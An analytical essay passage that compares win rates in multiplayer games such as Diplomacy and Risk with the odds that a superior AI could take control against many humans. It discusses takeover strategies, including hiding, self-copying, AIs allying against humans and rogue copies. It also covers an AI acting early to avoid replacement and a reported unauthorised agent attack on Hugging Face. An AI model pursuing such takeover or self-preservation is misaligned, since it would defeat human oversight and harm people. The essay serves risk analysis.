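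Risk and Commander are a fairer comparison because both combine luck with direct attacks. Yet Pierce's strength ratio in Commander is at least twice Arco's in Risk. The dice in Risk might matter more than the cards in Commander, or Risk players might be better at holding back a leader. But the difference could also come from the number of players in the records. Arco is one of 92 people who played in the relaxed games, while Pierce is at the top of a list of 34,589. The best player in a small group will usually stand out less than the best in a large one, even in the same game, so the world's best Risk players might have much higher ratios than Arco at the same tables.

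The opponents also differ. Commander tournaments generally match players with similar scores as the rounds go on, so Pierce faces harder opponents after winning. Arco and KeyMistake could choose when to play and perhaps whom to play with. Suphx met experienced players, but humans of its rank mostly played in a separate room that didn't admit programs. These differences can matter a lot, since Stockwell's strength ratio was almost twice as high at small events as at large ones.

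As in the Diplomacy rankings, picking out the best short records is misleading. A player called nise leads the relaxed Risk table, having won 75% of eight games, but won only 29% of 14 competitive ones. Bart, who won 35% of 40 relaxed games and 44% of 18 competitive ones, may be better than Arco, but 58 games are too few to tell. This problem hardly affects the mahjong figures, because Suphx played thousands of games and the human record combines many players.

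The comparison therefore doesn't support the hypothesis that combined attack is the main thing holding win rates down, but it can't rule it out either. If the best Diplomacy players would have a strength ratio of 10 without combined attacks, and those attacks brought it down to 4, Diplomacy would still rank far above mahjong. The records do rule out the idea that the freedom to attack a leader brings strong players back to an average level. Pierce wins 46% of pods at large events, against an average of 17%, even though all three opponents are free to attack.

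A comparison within one game would avoid most of these difficulties. Some of Arco's games used secret missions and others open conquest, with the same kind of dice and many of the same people. If rivals hold Arco back when they can see who is ahead, Arco's strength ratio should be higher in the games with secret missions. The missions also add some luck, which would make this difference harder to detect, so a clear difference would be good evidence that rivals do this.

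Two-player games between the same people would be an even better check, since a single opponent has nobody to combine with. At a strength ratio of 1.6, Arco should win 62% of such games against typical opponents from the relaxed tables. If Arco won 75% instead, the true ratio would be 3, and Arco should win about 48% of games at the relaxed tables. Arco actually wins 34% there, and the difference of 14 percentage points would be a first estimate of how much Arco's win rate falls when several opponents can turn on the leader.

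## What these win rates imply for a superior AI facing many humans

The best human players of Diplomacy, Commander and Risk finish first in about a third to a half of their games. These records are only weak evidence that an AI more capable than any human would also fail more often than not if everyone else had a reason to stop it. They come from players who are only a few times as strong as their opponents, in games where everyone can usually see who is ahead. A chance of success well below 50% for the AI could still be alarming if people could not try again after losing.

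### The argument from limited win rates

The argument has four steps:

1. In a free-for-all, even the best player wins only a limited share of games.
2. The other players combine against whoever is visibly ahead.
3. An AI that tried to take control of the world would be visibly ahead before it succeeded.
4. An AI could therefore be more capable than any human without gaining decisive power.

Nobody seems to have argued this from records of games. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The case she criticises makes three claims: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, most of those goals will be bad for humans, and the systems will be able to overpower humanity. Her doubts about the third claim are the relevant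 ones here.

Grace argues that people owe most of their power to the society around them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to outdo a project of that size on its own.

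She also thinks that money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy may matter as much as intelligence. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average. But most clever people aren't trying to take power, so we can't infer from these figures how often they would succeed if they tried. Games are better evidence on this point because nearly every player is trying to win.

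Companies are a closer comparison. Grace points out that the case for AI risk would apply almost unchanged to large corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. Corporations cause problems, but other people and organisations have mostly kept them under control. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that a corporation consists of relatively few humans, who struggle to coordinate and only partly share its aims. They expect AI systems to grow far beyond those limits.

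Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in an essay on Manifund, a website for funding projects, that power-seeking rivals with conflicting goals quite often settle into a balance that isn't catastrophic. He sees no reason to expect humans and AI to be a radical exception. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a case against AI doom, thinks a single AI could take control only if it were better than the vast majority of other agents, both human and artificial. The commenter considers this extremely unlikely because agents gain so much by specialising, but accepts that unspecialised AIs might eventually overtake even the best human specialists.

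Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and thinks they might take power in the long run. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to call it overwhelmingly likely. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* is less sceptical and calls all three claims in the original case likely.

Jenner and Treutlein's main reply is that it doesn't much matter whether the first superhuman AI could overpower humanity. They argue that some of people's goals are very hard to achieve, so people will keep building more capable systems until one could overpower humanity. If they are right, the win rates of players at one level of ability offer little reassurance, because AI systems will keep getting more capable.

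### How much stronger an AI would have to be

A player needs a strength ratio of 54 to win nine games in ten against six equally strong opponents who don't combine against the player. Samy Malki's ratio, the highest among tournament Diplomacy players with at least 100 boards, is 4.4, and the programs that played alone against six humans had ratios of about 2.2. These records can't show what happens at a ratio of 54.

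However, such a ratio is not unusual in chess. In the Elo rating system, a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. A ratio of 54 corresponds to a gap of about 690 points, and Malki's 4.4 to about 260. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human chess players at about 2,000 points, which is a ratio of 100,000. If the formula held, a player with that advantage would win 99.99% of games at a table of seven.

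Grace uses the chess figure to answer the objection that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to tell us much about AI. The same figure also shows how narrow a range of skill the Diplomacy records cover. The best tournament players mostly face people keen enough to travel to a tournament, so their typical opponent is probably well above a beginner. An AI could be much further ahead of all these players than they are of one another.

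The calculation so far assumes that opponents don't work together. Suppose that an alliance makes each of them k times as effective against the leader. The leader's chance of winning then becomes

p = w / (w + 6k).

Better tools would have the same effect. Grace argues that an AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, so the standard it has to beat keeps rising.

| Strength ratio w | Opponents act separately (k = 1) | Twice as effective (k = 2) | Nine times as effective (k = 9) |
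|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| 54 | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An alliance that doubles its members' effectiveness reduces the wins of a player like Malki by more than a third, but those of a player with a ratio of 54 by less than a tenth. So even if leader-bashing is what limits the best humans, it might have little effect on a much stronger player.

The AI's advantage could also grow. If its ratio started at 4 and doubled every year while its opponents did not improve, its chance of winning would rise from 40% to 91% in four years. To keep it at 40%, the opponents would have to become 16 times as effective. The doubling rate is hypothetical, but the example illustrates why Jenner and Treutlein care more about where AI is heading than about the first superhuman system.

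On the other hand, the formula may overestimate very strong players' chances of winning, because it allows those chances to approach 100% in any game. In riichi mahjong, luck probably prevents that. In Diplomacy, even the best possible attacker can't break a complete stalemate line unless a defender makes a mistake or changes sides. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". She expects a lot of it in competitive tasks, where being better than the opponent continues to help, but little in tasks that depend on predicting chaotic systems such as the weather.

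A very capable player might also win before the defenders complete a stalemate line, by predicting their moves. *Just for fun*, a proposal for a computer game about AI takeover, describes a variant of online Diplomacy in which an AI sees the humans' real orders 80% of the time and decoys the other 20%. If a leader had to guess correctly between two equally likely defences three times in a row, an ordinary player would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the AI would succeed 51% of the time even if the decoys always misled it. The AI would still fail against a complete stalemate line, which holds even if the attacker knows every order in advance.

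Nobody knows whether people could hold a position like that in the real world. Physical control of the computers an AI runs on, and of their electricity supply, is an obvious candidate. But many companies and governments own these computers, and all of them would have to be willing to switch the AI off while it was still useful to them.

### Would people see the threat and act on it?

Step 3 assumes that an AI seeking control would be visibly ahead. This is a safe assumption about a leader in Diplomacy, because every player can count the others' centres.

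An AI would probably start with much less than its rivals. In one future Grace describes, AI systems can't vote or own property, and people treat them with suspicion. She also thinks employers might prefer a less capable alternative they can trust, and that an AI's owners would probably keep the money it earned. Skilled Diplomacy players don't start with a comparable handicap, so in this respect their records may overstate an AI's chances.

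But opponents are unlikely to target a player who looks weak. *Just for fun* gives an example from StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases and armies in real time. The writer's brother was much better than the rest of the group combined, so in free-for-alls the others attacked him together. They overwhelmed him but let him escape with a few workers, and he rebuilt in hiding and won. The writer calls this typical of their games and compares it to some AI takeover scenarios.

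At first, the StarCraft players met all four conditions for stopping a leader: they saw the threat, could reach it, trusted one another enough and had a good reason to act. Once the brother hid, they could no longer see or reach him. An AI might be even harder to find, because it can copy itself to other computers. Readers of the proposal suggested a similar change to the game, in which most AIs are harmless tools and their owners can't tell when one starts acting for itself.

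An AI could also gain influence without taking anything from anyone, by doing good work that benefits its customers. Each customer would face the same choice as a Catan player offered a trade by the leader. Each gains by accepting, even if they would all be better off refusing together. The comparison is weaker if Grace is right about who keeps the proceeds, because the trades would then mainly strengthen the company that owned the AI.

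Jenner and Treutlein describe two ways in which people might react too late. They might drift into a much worse world without noticing, in which case nobody would ever look like the leader. Or their safety methods might work well up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail. People would then be like Diplomacy players who plan to unite when a rival reaches 16 centres, but see that rival jump from 12 to 20 in a year.

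People who see a threat may still disagree about what to do. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model to study infighting between people who prioritize AI's current harms, such as the loss of work for artists and writers, and people who prioritize future ones. The model also helps explain why groups facing a common threat have gained by uniting and why the threat has gained by dividing them. Successful Diplomacy soloists likewise divide their opponents when they encourage them to distrust one another.

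Events in September 2026 suggest that governments and companies are willing to talk but slow to make binding commitments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

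Governments made similar promises. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. President Trump and six technology companies then signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is voluntary according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The parties can break these promises, as Diplomacy players can break the ones they make in negotiations. But they were responding to rapid progress in AI, and an AI openly trying to take control might provoke a much stronger reaction.

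### One AI, many copies or several rivals

Even when each AI has a low win rate, the chance that one of them wins can be high. In the games with several copies of Cicero, each copy won at most 28% of the time on average, but together they won 83% of the time. The combined rate is the one that matters to the humans if they would be equally badly off whichever copy won.

The copies in those games were rivals. Copies that shared one aim could also stop fighting one another, which would make them stronger as a group. Even without that benefit, numbers make a large difference. Under the formula, a program with a ratio of 2.2 wins 27% of games alone against six humans. Four such programs against three humans would win

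4 × 2.2 / (4 × 2.2 + 3) = 75%.

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents acted together without authorisation in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

A side needs nine times the total strength of its opponents to win nine times in ten, whether it consists of one very capable agent or many moderately capable ones. For an AI, the relevant total is the strength of the people and organisations that would actually resist it, which we can't learn from games. Most people aren't competing for control of the world and have no direct way to stop somebody who is. Counting all eight billion people as separate opponents with a strength of 1 would give the AI a required strength of 72 billion, which is far too high.

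Grace also considers the new AI systems' combined capability. She writes that they probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. She adds that it matters how much of that capability the systems would use for their own aims, since most of them might be doing the work that people gave them.

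AI systems with different aims might hold one another back. Each would have a reason to stop whichever was closest to taking control, and people could support the weaker ones. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against relying on this. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) The post's main point is that powerful parties can negotiate with one another faster and more often than with weak ones, so their deals tend to leave out the weak, even when the powerful parties hate each other.

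The post illustrates this with a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. A clever member of the tribe tries to act as kingmaker by offering to help one power against the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two powers meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe. Hints about the plan come up in their bargaining until both know about it. The second power then makes the first a better offer than the tribe can, and the two powers split the gains.

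Alliances in Diplomacy often break down because players can't make binding promises. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that advanced AIs could avoid this problem by designing a successor whose aims were a weighted mixture of their own, then handing it all their resources. To trust the successor, they would need to verify its aims.

Any method for verifying an AI's aims might also help people find out which AIs to trust. The post's answer is that people in this scenario don't know such a method, and the AIs would have no reason to teach them one. But the AIs would be developing and using the method while people were watching, so they might struggle to keep it secret.

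A commenter on the post expects different alliances, with AIs that partly share human aims siding with humanity and the other AIs uniting against that alliance, as the Axis powers did against the Allies in the Second World War. The laboratory studies of three-player games can't show whether this is right, because their results conflict on whether the weaker players unite.

Rivalry could also lead an AI to act early. If stronger competitors will soon appear, or if its owners plan to replace it with a version that has different aims, its chances may get worse the longer it waits. It might then make an attempt even though it will probably fail. That would be dangerous, but it would also warn people while AIs were still relatively weak.

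### What a limited chance is worth

Whether an AI would attempt a takeover with a modest chance of success depends on what it stands to lose. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated.

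Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and cooperating with people is worth c. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds c. A Diplomacy player makes the same calculation when deciding whether to give up a four-way draw, worth 0.25, for a chance of a solo win. If the AI's chance of success is 10% and it could get a fifth of what it wants by cooperating, it does better to cooperate. If it expects its owners to shut it down next week whatever it does, it has nothing to lose by trying. Grace thinks that for most goals, taking over the world would take far too many resources to be worth considering.

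A low success rate could therefore protect people by discouraging attempts. It offers much less protection if AIs make many attempts anyway. If each has a 10% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

To keep the total below 10%, people would have to reduce the chance for each attempt to about 1%.

Ten attempts may not be many if copies of an AI can go rogue one at a time, because the number of attempts could then grow with the number of copies in use. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* contrasts this danger with one in which all the copies plot in secret and go rogue at the same time. The post describes somebody's individual copy going rogue alone as almost bound to happen unless people change course.

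But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, so the overall chance of success could be much lower or much higher than 65%. In each row of the table below, the first attempt has a 10% chance of success.

| How the ten attempts are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They all succeed or all fail | 10% |
| The chance halves after each failure | 19% |
| They are independent | 65% |
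| The chance rises by two percentage points after each failure | 88% |
| Exactly one of ten routes is open, and each attempt tries a new one | 100% |

In the first row, the 10% reflects uncertainty about whether AIs of this kind are strong enough at all. If they aren't, repeated attempts don't help. In the second row, people learn from each attack and improve their defences. In the fourth, the AIs learn from their failures, or newer and more capable AIs make the later attempts.

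The last row describes a situation like trying to enter a building with ten doors, one of which is unlocked. Someone who tries one door at random has a 10% chance of getting in, but is certain to get in if they can try all ten. A large number of AIs probing different defences might be like someone who can try every door, unless people noticed the first few attempts and checked the remaining defences.

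We can't tell from game win rates which row is the most realistic. Diplomacy players reset the board after each game and carry over only what they have learned and what they think of one another. After a failed takeover, people might delete the AI and pass stricter laws. Or the AI might keep some of the money, copies or allies it had gained and start its next attempt from a stronger position.

Diplomacy players who stop a leader usually get a draw, which leaves the leader in place. In the game where opponents held Turkey at 16 centres, the site's moderators had to end play. Nobody has that authority outside a game. People would have to contain the AI for as long as it existed, and if containment had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would probably fail within 14 years. They could use that time to shut the AI down or to build systems they could trust, but only if enough of them still agreed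 that it was a threat.
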